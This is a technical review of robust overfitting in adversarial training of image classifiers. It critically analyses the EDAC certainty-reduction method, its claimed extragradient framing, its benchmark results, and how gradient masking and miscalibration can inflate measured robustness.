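The label and game explanations conflict in places. If ambiguous labels alone caused overfitting, it should keep growing with the perturbation budget, but Wang and colleagues found that it peaked at around 10/255 and then declined. On the other hand, the experiment with fixed perturbations produced overfitting with no attacker responding to the network. Dong, Liu and Shang also saw overfitting at a constant learning rate. Robust accuracy in their larger network began to recover after 1,000 epochs, so they regard robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent curve. Rice and colleagues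 had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate phenomena, but they trained for far fewer epochs.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives a more recent explanation, which is that the network stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to rule out animals, but they also raise the "truck" logit on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels.

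To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributes to each class's logit and compared the classes. The overlap grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, then fell sharply by the end. The overlap changed little when the network learned from another model's probabilities instead of one-class labels, a method that also reduces robust overfitting. This evidence is correlational, but it helps explain why softer labels work.

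*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last one. The network still classified them correctly without a perturbation, so it had kept the useful features but lost the margin that protected its predictions from perturbations.

Fitting the training set closely does not always cause this loss. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can approach zero robust training loss while its robust test error stays small, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation. In a different simplified setting, however, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that training produces a network that does well on clean test images and badly on perturbed ones. The amount of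 data matters too. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models.

### The overconfidence hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced EDAC, propose that overconfidence is a cause of robust overfitting. Adversarial training rewards the network for becoming increasingly certain about perturbed training images. Its predictions on perturbed test images remain uncertain, so it trains on inputs unlike those it will face. Training on adversarial examples that the network is less certain about would make the training and test inputs more alike.

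Their first evidence is a set of heatmaps for CIFAR-10, made with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Each row is a true class $j$, each column is a predicted class $k$, and each cell is

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\text{number of adversarial examples from class } j \text{ that the model labels } k}{\text{number of examples from class } j}.$$

At the last checkpoint, the training heatmap is concentrated on the diagonal, while the test heatmap is much more spread out. At the best checkpoint, the training heatmap is more even and looks more like the test one.

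Each cell in these heatmaps counts predicted labels regardless of the network's confidence, so an image contributes the same amount whether its label has a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. The diagonal is the robust accuracy for each class. Robust overfitting means that this accuracy is higher in training than in testing, so the heatmaps mostly show the same problem in more detail.

The same is true of the "label-level variance" (actually a standard deviation) that Zhang and colleagues calculate from each row. If a class has robust accuracy $a$ and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the standard deviation is $|a - 0.1|/3$. It is 0.27 at 90% accuracy and 0.13 at 50%, whatever the network's confidence.

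### Adversarial certainty

Their other measure, adversarial certainty, uses the logits. Let $x'_i$ be the adversarial example that an attack produces from $x_i$ against the model with weights $\theta$. For $n$ images and $K$ classes,

$$\mathrm{AC}(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}\big(g(x'_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(g) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K (g_k - \bar g)^2,$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean of the logits. The last checkpoint had higher adversarial certainty than the best one on the training images. This is more direct evidence of overconfidence than the heatmaps.

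For the logits $(4, 1, 1)$, the mean is 2 and the variance is $(4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2$. Halving the logits gives $(2, 0.5, 0.5)$, with a variance of 0.5. The predicted class stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.91 to 0.69.

A network can therefore lower its adversarial certainty without becoming more robust. Halving every logit for every input changes no predicted label, so exactly the same perturbations fool the network. If the attack also finds the same images as before, adversarial certainty falls by three quarters. (It may not, since PGD is sensitive to the scale of the logits, as Croce and Hein found.)

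Rescaling can still affect later training. Halving the logits raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.09 to 0.37 and makes its gradient with respect to the correct logit about 3.4 times as large. The network can therefore learn more from an image it already classifies correctly. This might help, but the network can also reduce the loss by making the logits larger again.

Variance also doesn't depend on which class is correct. If the first class is the true one, $(1, 4, 1)$ is a confident mistake, but its variance is 2, the same as for the correct prediction $(4, 1, 1)$.

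The first version of the paper takes the square root of each image's variance before averaging, and the fourth version does not. For the two sets of logits above, the first version gives 1.41 and 0.71. The change also affects training. Without the square root, the gradient with respect to the logits grows with their spread, so it affects the most certain examples most, whereas with the square root it has the same length for every example whose logits are not all equal. The two definitions can also rank models differently. If one model has standard deviations of 1 and 3 on two images and another has 2.1 on both, the first model is less certain by the old definition (2 against 2.1) and more certain by the new one (5 against 4.41).

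Zhang and colleagues also tried lowering certainty directly. They took the last checkpoint of plain adversarial training and trained it for one more epoch with EDAC, which adds a step on the weights to reduce adversarial certainty. Certainty kept falling as they raised the step size from 0.1 to 2.0, but robust accuracy rose only until the step size reached 1.3 and then declined. When they started from the best checkpoint instead, the gains were smaller, and robust accuracy did not decline at step sizes up to 2.0. So reducing certainty can help an overfitted network, but reducing it too far can undo some of the gain.

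The exact measure of certainty seems to matter less. At the last checkpoint, robust accuracy was 45.55% with logit variance, 44.40% with the network's confidence, and 44.27% with the entropy of its predictions.

### A theorem for a linear classifier

The fourth version of the paper adds a theorem linking lower certainty to better robustness. It concerns artificial data with two equally likely labels, $y = \pm1$. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p > 1/2$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. The classifier is

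$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \cdots + x_{d+1}}{w}\right), \qquad w > 0,$$

so a larger $w$ means more reliance on the strong feature.

The attacker leaves the strong feature alone and moves the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $(\eta - \varepsilon)y$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, accuracy under this shift is

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = p\,\Phi\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)+w}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)-w}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

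Training is one gradient step that raises this accuracy, $\hat w = w + \alpha\, \partial R_\varepsilon/\partial w$. The theorem covers positive training shifts between $\eta - w/d$ and $\eta$. Within that range, a larger shift lowers certainty and increases $\hat w$, and the larger $\hat w$ improves accuracy under any test shift from $\eta$ to $2\eta$.

For example, when $d = 100$, $p = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.2$, $w = 10$ and $\alpha = 100$, accuracy at a test shift of 0.3 is 45.2% before the update.

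| Training shift | Accuracy on the shifted training data | Certainty in the theorem | $w$ after the update | Accuracy at a test shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 0.109 | 10.09 | 45.5% |
| 0.2 | 77.3% | 0.081 | 11.94 | 52.0% |

With the larger shift, the weak features carry no useful information on average, so the update moves the classifier much further toward the strong feature.

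"Certainty" has a different meaning here. The proof replaces logit variance with

$$\frac{2R_\varepsilon^2 - 2R_\varepsilon + 1}{8},$$

which depends only on accuracy and increases with it above 50%. Lower certainty in the theorem therefore means that the attack succeeds more often. The result is that one training step against a stronger attack can help against a still stronger one.

The theorem changes the attack while keeping the weights fixed, whereas EDAC keeps the attack budget fixed and changes the weights to lower certainty. The theorem calculates accuracy over the whole data distribution, with no finite training set to memorise and no gap between training and test data. It therefore cannot explain robust overfitting, even for this classifier, and it does not cover multiple updates or deep networks. Zhang and colleagues extend it to worst-case perturbations in the infinity norm, which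 also move the strong feature, but keep the same data model, single update and definition of certainty.

In an experiment closer to the theorem, training with EDAC at a budget of 12/255 instead of 8/255 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 45.55% to 47.96% at the last checkpoint. This supports training against stronger attacks, which need not involve logit variance.

### Other ways to reduce confidence or soften attacks

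Friendly adversarial training changes the input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that full-strength PGD can push an image so far into another class that fitting it damages the classifier. They instead look for the perturbed image with the lowest loss that the network still misclassifies by a set margin:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \min_{y'} L(\theta, x+\delta, y') \ge \rho.$$

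In practice, the method runs PGD and stops it $\tau$ steps after the first misclassification. With $\tau = 0$, an attack on an image of the first class might stop at logits of $(2.5, 2.6, 1)$, which have a variance of 0.54. Ordinary PGD might continue to $(1, 4, 1)$, with a variance of 2. Stopping early saves computation and improves clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy competitive.

But if the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for its full number of steps. Late in training, when the network classifies most adversarial training examples correctly, friendly adversarial training is therefore almost the same as PGD training. It does little about the confident, correct predictions that are the problem according to the overconfidence hypothesis.

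Confidence-calibrated adversarial training changes the target. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, mix the one-class label with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac1K, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^\rho.$$

Here $\rho$ controls how quickly the target approaches a uniform distribution as the perturbation grows. With ten classes and $\rho = 10$, a perturbation using a tenth of the budget gives the correct class a target probability of 0.41. At half the budget, the target is almost uniform. The method also changes the attack to maximize the highest confidence in any wrong class, and it uses clean images for half of each batch.

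The resulting model is meant to reject strongly perturbed images rather than classify them correctly. It rejects any input on which its confidence falls below a threshold, set so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. Stutz and colleagues found that this also protected against kinds of attack not used in training. They count a rejected attack as a success, so their robustness figures are not directly comparable with ordinary robust accuracy.

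Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, change the loss. Their method, RCAD, trains on clean images with the usual cross-entropy loss and adds a reward for uncertainty on a second, heavily altered copy:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \lambda H_\theta(\tilde x), \qquad \tilde x = x - \alpha\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

$H_\theta$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The step $\alpha$ is about ten times as large as in ordinary adversarial training, so the altered copy no longer resembles a normal image. Such a step exaggerates accidental patterns in the training data, and Setlur and colleagues wanted the network to stop relying on them. RCAD improved clean test accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, typically by 1 to 3 points, and took at most 1.3 times as long as standard training. These results are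 for clean images, so they do not show that lower confidence improves robustness to attack. EDAC reduces certainty on images within the attack budget and still trains the network to give them their original labels.

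## The EDAC algorithm and how far it is an extragradient method

EDAC lowers certainty and trains on the original labels in two separate steps on the weights, each with its own attack. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Attack the current weights $\theta_t$ with PGD to get perturbed images.
2. Compute the logits on those images and average their variance, which gives the adversarial certainty $\mathrm{AC}(\theta_t)$.
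3. Move the weights against the gradient of $\mathrm{AC}$, with step size $\lambda$.
4. Attack the moved weights, starting again from the clean images.
5. From the moved weights, take a step against the gradient of the loss on the new perturbed images, with learning rate $\gamma$.

In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1/2} = \theta_t - \lambda\nabla\mathrm{AC}(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_{t+1/2} - \gamma\nabla L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_{t+1/2}),$$

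where $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the loss on the images that PGD finds. Lines 4 and 5 are ordinary adversarial training, but on a model that the first three lines have just made less certain. With ten-step PGD, each update takes 22 forward-backward passes, twice as many as plain adversarial training.

The two steps can work against each other. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the logits on a perturbed image are $(4, 1, 1)$. The gradient of the variance with respect to the logits is $(1.33, -0.67, -0.67)$, so the certainty step pushes the correct logit down and the others up. The cross-entropy gradient is $(-0.09, 0.05, 0.05)$, which points in exactly the opposite direction and is about 15 times smaller.

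If the logits are $(1, 4, 1)$, a confident mistake, the gradients are $(-0.67, 1.33, -0.67)$ and $(-0.95, 0.91, 0.05)$. Both steps now raise the correct logit and lower the largest wrong one. EDAC therefore restrains the network on images it already classifies confidently and correctly, and helps it correct its confident mistakes.

### Gradients through the attack

The perturbed images depend on the weights, so the gradient of $\mathrm{AC}$ could include the effect of the weights on the images. The equations don't specify whether it does, but for signed PGD the computed gradient is the same either way. The attack uses the weights only to choose the sign of each pixel's step, and a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of the perturbed image with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. Attacks with a 2-norm budget usually follow a normalised gradient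 instead of its sign, so for them including this effect would change the computed gradient.

Even so, holding the images fixed is harder to justify for certainty than for the loss, because Danskin's theorem allows it only for the quantity that the attacker maximises, which is the loss.

For example, suppose the attacker maximises $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, so that the best $\delta$ is $\theta$. The slope of this maximum with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta$, whether or not we hold $\delta$ fixed. But the slope of $\theta\delta$ is $2\theta$ if $\delta$ changes with the weight $\theta$, and $\theta$ if we hold $\delta$ fixed. So the certainty step may lower certainty by more or less than its gradient predicts once the attacker responds. Certainty did fall in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

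### The extragradient label

In the first version of the paper, from 2023, Zhang and colleagues presented the extra step as extragradient-type. Plain methods for min-max problems can get stuck in cycles, and they argued that an extra step can help training escape. They acknowledged that their extra step differs from the usual one because it uses adversarial certainty instead of the training loss.

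The later version renames the method DAC, for "Decrease Adversarial Certainty", and drops the extragradient framing, but the update is the same. In slides for ICLR 2025, Zhang and colleagues call it a "two-step optimization".

Extragradient computes two gradients per update, as Gidel and colleagues note, and so does EDAC. But EDAC lacks both defining properties of an extragradient method. Its first gradient is of certainty and its second is of the loss, and it applies the second step to the weights the first step produced instead of returning to the original weights.

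A problem with a single weight shows how much this matters. Let the loss be $L = (w-2)^2/2$ and the certainty be $C = w^2/2$, so reducing the loss moves $w$ toward 2 and reducing the certainty moves it toward 0. The weight starts at $w = 1$, and both step sizes are 0.1.

| Method | Point after the first step | Loss gradient there | Second step starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on $L$ | none | none | none | 1.10 |
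| Extragradient on $L$ | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1 | 1.09 |
| EDAC | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| Certainty step, then return to the start | 0.9 | −1.1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| One gradient step on $L + C$ | none | none | none | 1.00 |

EDAC is close to a single step on the combined loss and far from extragradient. The version that returns to the starting point is not extragradient either, because its trial step still follows the wrong gradient. This version goes slightly farther than gradient descent because its trial step leads away from the minimum of $L$, to a point where the slope is steeper.

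### Where the difference of 0.01 comes from

Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at the starting weights. Expanding the loss gradient at the moved weights gives

$$\nabla L(\theta - \lambda\nabla C) \approx \nabla L(\theta) - \lambda H\nabla C(\theta),$$

so an EDAC update is approximately

$$\theta - \lambda\nabla C - \gamma\nabla L + \lambda\gamma H\nabla C.$$

The first three terms are one gradient step on $L + (\lambda/\gamma)C$. The last is the only trace of having taken two steps. In the example, it is the product of the two step sizes, the curvature of $L$ and the slope of certainty:

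$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.01.$$

This term exists because the loss step partly undoes the certainty step. The certainty step moves $w$ by $-0.1$, which makes the loss gradient steeper by 0.1, and the loss step then reverses a tenth of the move. In general, the loss step reverses a fraction $\gamma c$ of the certainty step along a direction where the loss has curvature $c$, so it would cancel almost all of the certainty step where $\gamma c$ is close to 1.

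The corresponding expansion for extragradient on $L$, with both steps of size $\gamma$, is

$$\theta - \gamma\nabla L + \gamma^2H\nabla L.$$

The extragradient correction involves the gradient of the loss. In a min-max game, the same kind of term pulls the iterates toward the solution and stops them from circling it. EDAC's correction instead involves the gradient of certainty, which need not point toward a solution of the original problem.

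### Whether a certainty step can stop cycling

A step on a second objective can stop a cycle, but in a different way. In the game $uv$, for example, the minimiser can take an extra step on $u^2/2$ before each round. The maximiser then responds to the new $u$, and the minimiser takes its ordinary step from that $u$, as in EDAC. With all step sizes equal to 0.1, the players spiral in to the origin, and their squared distance from it falls by about 10% per round in the long run. Without the extra step, the method is alternating GDA, and the players circle the origin forever.

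The extra objective damps the minimiser's motion, and in this example it also happens to pull toward the solution. If we replace it with $(u-1)^2/2$, the iterates still stop circling, but they settle at about $(-0.11, 1.11)$ instead of the origin, which is the only saddle point. Extragradient cannot shift the solution in this way, because both of its steps vanish where $F$ is zero.

The 2023 argument has some merit, because an extra step can damp a cycle without being an extragradient step. But the argument holds only if cycling is a problem. Standard adversarial training restarts the attack before every weight update, which removes the most obvious source of cycling, and free training does well even though it updates both the weights and the perturbation by plain gradient steps.

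### Where EDAC comes to rest

The one-weight example also differs from extragradient in the long run. Gradient descent and extragradient both converge to $w = 2$, the minimum of the loss. If we repeat the EDAC update, it settles where its two steps cancel:

$$w = \frac{2\gamma}{\gamma + \lambda - \gamma\lambda}.$$

With both step sizes at 0.1, this is 1.05. The certainty step then lowers the weight to 0.95 and the loss step returns it to 1.05, so the weight alternates between two points on either side of 1, the minimum of $L + C$.

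The resting point depends on the ratio of the two step sizes, so it matters whether $\lambda$ shrinks during training. Zhang and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150, but they give no schedule for $\lambda$. In the example, dividing only $\gamma$ by ten moves the resting point from 1.05 to 0.18, close to the minimum of certainty. Dividing both by ten moves it to 1.005.

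If $\lambda$ stays constant in real training, the pressure toward low certainty, relative to the loss, grows to ten times its initial strength at epoch 100 and a hundred times at epoch 150. That would help explain an effect on robust overfitting, which sets in soon after the first learning-rate cut. If $\lambda$ shrinks with the learning rate, their relative strength stays the same. Anyone reimplementing EDAC from the equations would have to choose between a constant and a shrinking $\lambda$, which could change the results substantially.

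### The single-step variant

If EDAC is nearly a gradient step on a combined loss, one can simply take that step. Zhang and colleagues do this in a variant called EDAC_Reg, later DAC_Reg, which minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{AC}(\theta), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

It attacks the current weights once, computes both terms on the same perturbed images and takes one step on their sum. The update therefore needs 11 forward-backward passes with ten-step PGD, the same as plain adversarial training. On one GPU, an epoch took 80 seconds, compared with 143 for the two-step method.

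The variant also makes it easier to see that the certainty term is ordinary regularisation, in the same family as the penalties on confident predictions described earlier, and needs no look-ahead. Cross-entropy alone keeps falling as the correct logit grows, but with the certainty term added, the loss eventually starts to rise. If three logits could vary freely, the combined loss would be lowest when the correct class had a probability of about 88% with $\beta = 0.1$, and about 57% with $\beta = 1$.

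Setting $\beta = \lambda/\gamma$ makes the two methods agree to first order. The remaining differences are the term $\lambda\gamma H\nabla C$ and the second attack, which generates the images for the loss step against the moved weights. A fixed $\beta$ keeps the balance between the two objectives constant when the learning rate falls, while EDAC does this only if $\lambda$ falls too.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the variant came within 0.2 points of the two-step method at the last checkpoint of a small network, but fell about three points short on a larger one. The two-step structure might help on the larger network. But Zhang and colleagues don't report matching $\beta$ to $\lambda/\gamma$, so the gap could also come from the two methods penalising certainty by different amounts.

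### How far the weights may move

Minimising certainty without a limit would ruin the model. A network that gives every class the same logit on every image has a certainty of zero, but it has learned nothing. Its loss is also the same for every image, so PGD has no gradient to follow and the second attack produces nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict the search to a region $\mathcal C(\theta)$ around the current weights, and write the goal as

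$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta', x_i+\delta_i, y_i), \qquad \theta' = \arg\min_{\vartheta\in\mathcal C(\theta)} \mathrm{AC}(\vartheta).$$

The paper calls this a min-max-min problem and treats the two-step update as an approximate way to solve it. The algorithm sets no explicit boundary on the region. EDAC takes one certainty step per update, and $\lambda$ controls the size of that step.

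Solving the stated problem exactly could defeat its purpose. Suppose that in the one-weight example a single certainty step gives the moved weight, so that $\theta' = 0.9w$. The loss at $\theta'$ is lowest when $\theta' = 2$, which requires $w = 2.22$. The outer minimisation compensates in advance for the certainty step, leaving $w$ with a higher certainty than plain training would. EDAC avoids this because, unlike extragradient, it never returns to $w$. Each loss step continues from the less certain weights, so the certainty steps accumulate and reduce certainty in this example.

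The one-epoch test described earlier was a search for the limit on $\lambda$. Starting from the last checkpoint of plain adversarial training, robust accuracy peaked at about $\lambda = 1.3$, although certainty kept falling at larger values. Zhang and colleagues concluded that lower certainty improves robustness as long as the weights stay inside the feasible region.

This conclusion is close to circular, because the edge of the region is located by finding where lower certainty stops helping. The experiment shows that this checkpoint has a best step size, but it gives no way to predict that step size without measuring robust accuracy.

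The steps are also surprisingly large. If the extra epoch used the original run's final learning rate of 0.001, then $\lambda = 1.3$ is 1,300 times that rate. Taking a raw gradient step of that size for every batch would probably damage a trained network, yet robust accuracy improved. Perhaps the implementation multiplies $\lambda$ by the learning rate, in which case the certainty step would shrink during training after all.

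In a second test, Zhang and colleagues split a step of 0.7 into as many as ten equal parts to check that the result did not depend on taking one large step. As certainty fell, the gain in robust accuracy again grew and then shrank. In a third test, as a control, they took a checkpoint every 20 epochs and trained each one for another epoch, with and without the certainty step. Certainty was consistently lower and robust accuracy higher with the step, for plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

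None of these tests compares EDAC with a version that returns to the starting weights, or with a true extragradient step on the loss. The tests support lowering certainty by a moderate amount, and the single-step variant also does this.

Starting from the best checkpoint produced no such decline in robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues infer that the feasible region is larger for this model, and that an overconfident model needs a more carefully chosen step. But the gradient of logit variance grows with the spread of the logits, so the same $\lambda$ can move an overconfident network farther. The last checkpoint might therefore tolerate as much movement as the best one but reach the limit at a smaller $\lambda$. Plotting robust accuracy against the distance the weights moved would help to separate these explanations.

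## EDAC compared with plain adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues tested EDAC on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They used two networks, PreActResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-34-10 ("small" and "large" below). Each run trained for 200 epochs on ten-step PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. They report results for the last checkpoint of each run and for the best one, the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test images.

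The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, the strictest of the paper's tests. "Single-step" refers to EDAC_Reg, the variant that adds the certainty penalty to the training loss.

| Data set, network | Plain, best | EDAC, best | Single-step, best | Plain, last | EDAC, last | Single-step, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 45.71% | 48.20% | 47.02% | 39.66% | 42.78% | 42.41% |
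| CIFAR-10, large | 51.94% | 53.33% | 44.99% | 45.84% | 49.75% | 44.24% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 23.45% | 23.95% | 23.40% | 18.52% | 19.09% | 19.29% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 25.46% | 27.08% | 26.71% | 22.76% | 23.66% | 22.68% |
| SVHN, small | 46.02% | 48.23% | 47.39% | 39.52% | 40.68% | 41.10% |
| SVHN, large | 49.50% | 50.42% | 49.95% | 41.71% | 42.33% | 42.46% |

EDAC had higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, it raised robust accuracy from 45.71% to 48.20% at the best checkpoint and from 39.66% to 42.78% at the last. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose in five of the six settings, although methods that improve robustness often reduce it. It fell only on CIFAR-10 with the large network, from 85.86% to 85.10%.

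### Early stopping and the baseline

In every row, the best checkpoint of plain training beats the last checkpoint of EDAC. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, stopping plain training at the right time gives 45.71%, about three points more than running EDAC to the end. EDAC therefore doesn't replace early stopping, although the two work well together.

EDAC raises robust accuracy at both the best and last checkpoints more reliably than it narrows the gap between them, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure robust overfitting. They also conclude from their CIFAR-10 results that EDAC consistently reduces this overfitting. Under AutoAttack, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank from 6.1 to 5.4 points on the small network and from 6.1 to 3.6 on the large one, but it grew on SVHN with both networks and on CIFAR-100 with the large one.

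A test that delayed the start of EDAC supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained the small network on CIFAR-10 and turned EDAC on only at epoch 101 or 151, when the learning rate falls. These figures are for PGD-20.

| EDAC starts at | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Never (plain training) | 49.23% | 41.51% |
| Epoch 151 | 49.85% | 45.68% |
| Epoch 101 | 50.49% | 45.84% |
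| Epoch 1 | 52.20% | 45.55% |

Using EDAC for only the last 50 epochs of training produced the whole gain at the last checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, however, more than half of the three-point gain depended on using EDAC during the first 100 epochs, before robust overfitting normally begins. EDAC must therefore do more than counter robust overfitting, and countering it may not be the more useful effect, since early stopping can also do that.

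The baseline may also be a little weak, which would make it easier to improve on. With the same budget, Rice and colleagues got 53.3% under PGD from early-stopped plain training on a small network, four points above the plain baseline here and one point above EDAC. Differences in the attack and the training details could explain part of this gap.

### The cost, and the single-step variant

Training for 200 epochs takes about 7.9 hours with EDAC (143 seconds per epoch) and about 4.4 hours with the single-step variant (80 seconds per epoch). Starting EDAC at epoch 101 would save 22% of the 7.9 hours, but it lowers the best checkpoint's score by 1.7 points.

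None of the comparisons gave plain training the same amount of computation as EDAC. Extra epochs would probably not help plain training, because it already overfits. The extra computation could instead be used for a stronger training attack. Plain training with 20-step PGD needs 21 forward-backward passes per update, almost the same as EDAC's 22, so it would be a natural control. The computation could also be used for a larger network. Moving from the small network to the large one raised the best checkpoint of plain training on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points, though the large network needs far more computation to train and run.

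The comparison also lacks a control for the perturbation budget. Training EDAC with the larger budget of 12/255 improved its last checkpoint and raised its best checkpoint's accuracy from 52.20% to 53.32% under PGD-20 at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues don't report plain adversarial training at 12/255, so it is unclear how much of EDAC's gain a larger training budget would give without the certainty step.

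The comparison with the single-step variant is the closest thing to a test of whether certainty needs its own step. At the best checkpoint, the two-step method did better in all six settings, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points in five of them. At the last checkpoint, the variant was slightly ahead in three. The later version of the paper also applies both methods to TRADES and MART on the small network, where the two-step method did better at every best checkpoint, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Its advantage at the best checkpoint is consistent but small, given that it takes 79% longer.

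The exception is CIFAR-10 with the large network, where the variant reached 44.99%, 8.3 points below EDAC and 7 points below plain training. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues presented results like this as support for extragradient-type steps.

A poorly tuned penalty seems more likely. The variant's best checkpoint in this run had a clean accuracy of 76.89%, nearly nine points below that of its last checkpoint. In the other settings, the clean accuracies of the best and last checkpoints are within two points. This suggests that the best checkpoint came from early in training, and that the run never got the usual jump in robust accuracy when the learning rate fell. The same penalty strength may have been too high for this network. Trying several values of $\beta$ to check this would take little compute and be much more informative than one bad run.

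### The SVHN result

EDAC's largest reported gain is on SVHN with the large network, where PGD-20 accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by 14.5 points. The first version of the paper singles this out as confirmation that the method works. AutoAttack gives a very different picture:

| Attack | Plain | EDAC | Single-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 53.43% | 67.95% | 65.96% |
| PGD-100 | 52.77% | 64.85% | 63.68% |
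| CW | 50.43% | 65.09% | 63.87% |
| AutoAttack | 49.50% | 50.42% | 49.95% |

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to the truth. By that figure, EDAC gains 0.9 points over plain adversarial training. For about one test image in six, AutoAttack found a harmful perturbation that PGD-20 had missed within the same budget.

Some gap between the two attacks is normal. It is 3.9 points for the plain model here and 4.0 for EDAC on CIFAR-10 with the small network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack for a fast single-step training method on CIFAR-10, a gap of 8.9 points. EDAC's gap of 17.5 points on SVHN is about twice that.

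### How confidence can mislead an attack

One possible explanation is the change in confidence, since EDAC reduces the spread of the logits. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows that changing a text classifier's confidence can make it look more robust than it is. The paper divides a trained model's logits by a constant, called the temperature, which leaves its real robustness unchanged. But at a very low temperature, which makes the model almost certain of every answer, accuracy under the word-substitution attack TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. This happened because the attack is guided by changes in the predicted probabilities, which had almost stopped changing.

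An attacker can undo this by resetting the temperature to a sensible value, finding adversarial texts on the rescaled model and then using them on the original. Under this attack, accuracy fell back to 17.8%. The same attack removed nearly all the apparent robustness of a text version of Danskin's Descent Direction, reducing its accuracy from 56.5% to 18.4%. The method's gradient normalisation step had accidentally made the model overconfident.

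EDAC lowers confidence, and very low confidence can also interfere with attacks. The effect was smaller in the text experiments. Accuracy under a character-level attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%, but fell to 22.0% when the temperature was chosen to make the attack strongest.

Something similar can happen with images. Suppose the logits are $(4, 3, 0)$ and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy gradient pushes toward the second class about 20 times as hard as toward the third, because it weights each wrong class by its predicted probability. Dividing the logits by ten reduces this ratio to about 1.35, so the attack pushes toward both wrong classes almost equally instead of concentrating on the one it could easily reach.

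But this can't be the whole explanation for SVHN, because the CW attack failed as well. The CW loss is a difference between logits. Dividing all the logits by the same constant shrinks this loss but doesn't change the sign of its gradient, so the attack takes the same steps, apart from rounding. If EDAC had only rescaled the logits, CW accuracy should have stayed near the AutoAttack figure, but it was 65.09%.

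The study of text classifiers also reports a result that fits poorly with EDAC. Training at a high temperature made the classifiers more robust even after the attacker had corrected for confidence, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%. Such training pushes the logits of different classes further apart, which would normally raise adversarial certainty as Zhang and colleagues define it. Robustness therefore improved while logit variance probably increased, the opposite of what EDAC aims for, although text classifiers are very different from image classifiers under PGD.

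### Gradient masking and how to test for it

A better candidate explanation for SVHN is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer lead attacks to adversarial examples that still exist. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that it can appear by chance. They trained models on CIFAR-100 that differed only in random seed. The table shows two of them.

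| Attack | Regular model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Square Attack alone | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Anyone who tested only with PGD-10 would choose the second model, which is about half as robust. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it should normally be weaker than attacks that do. When it is much stronger, the gradients are misleading. The unstable model's loss surface was also jagged. The problem occurred in seven of ten seeds with these settings and in none with batches twice as large.

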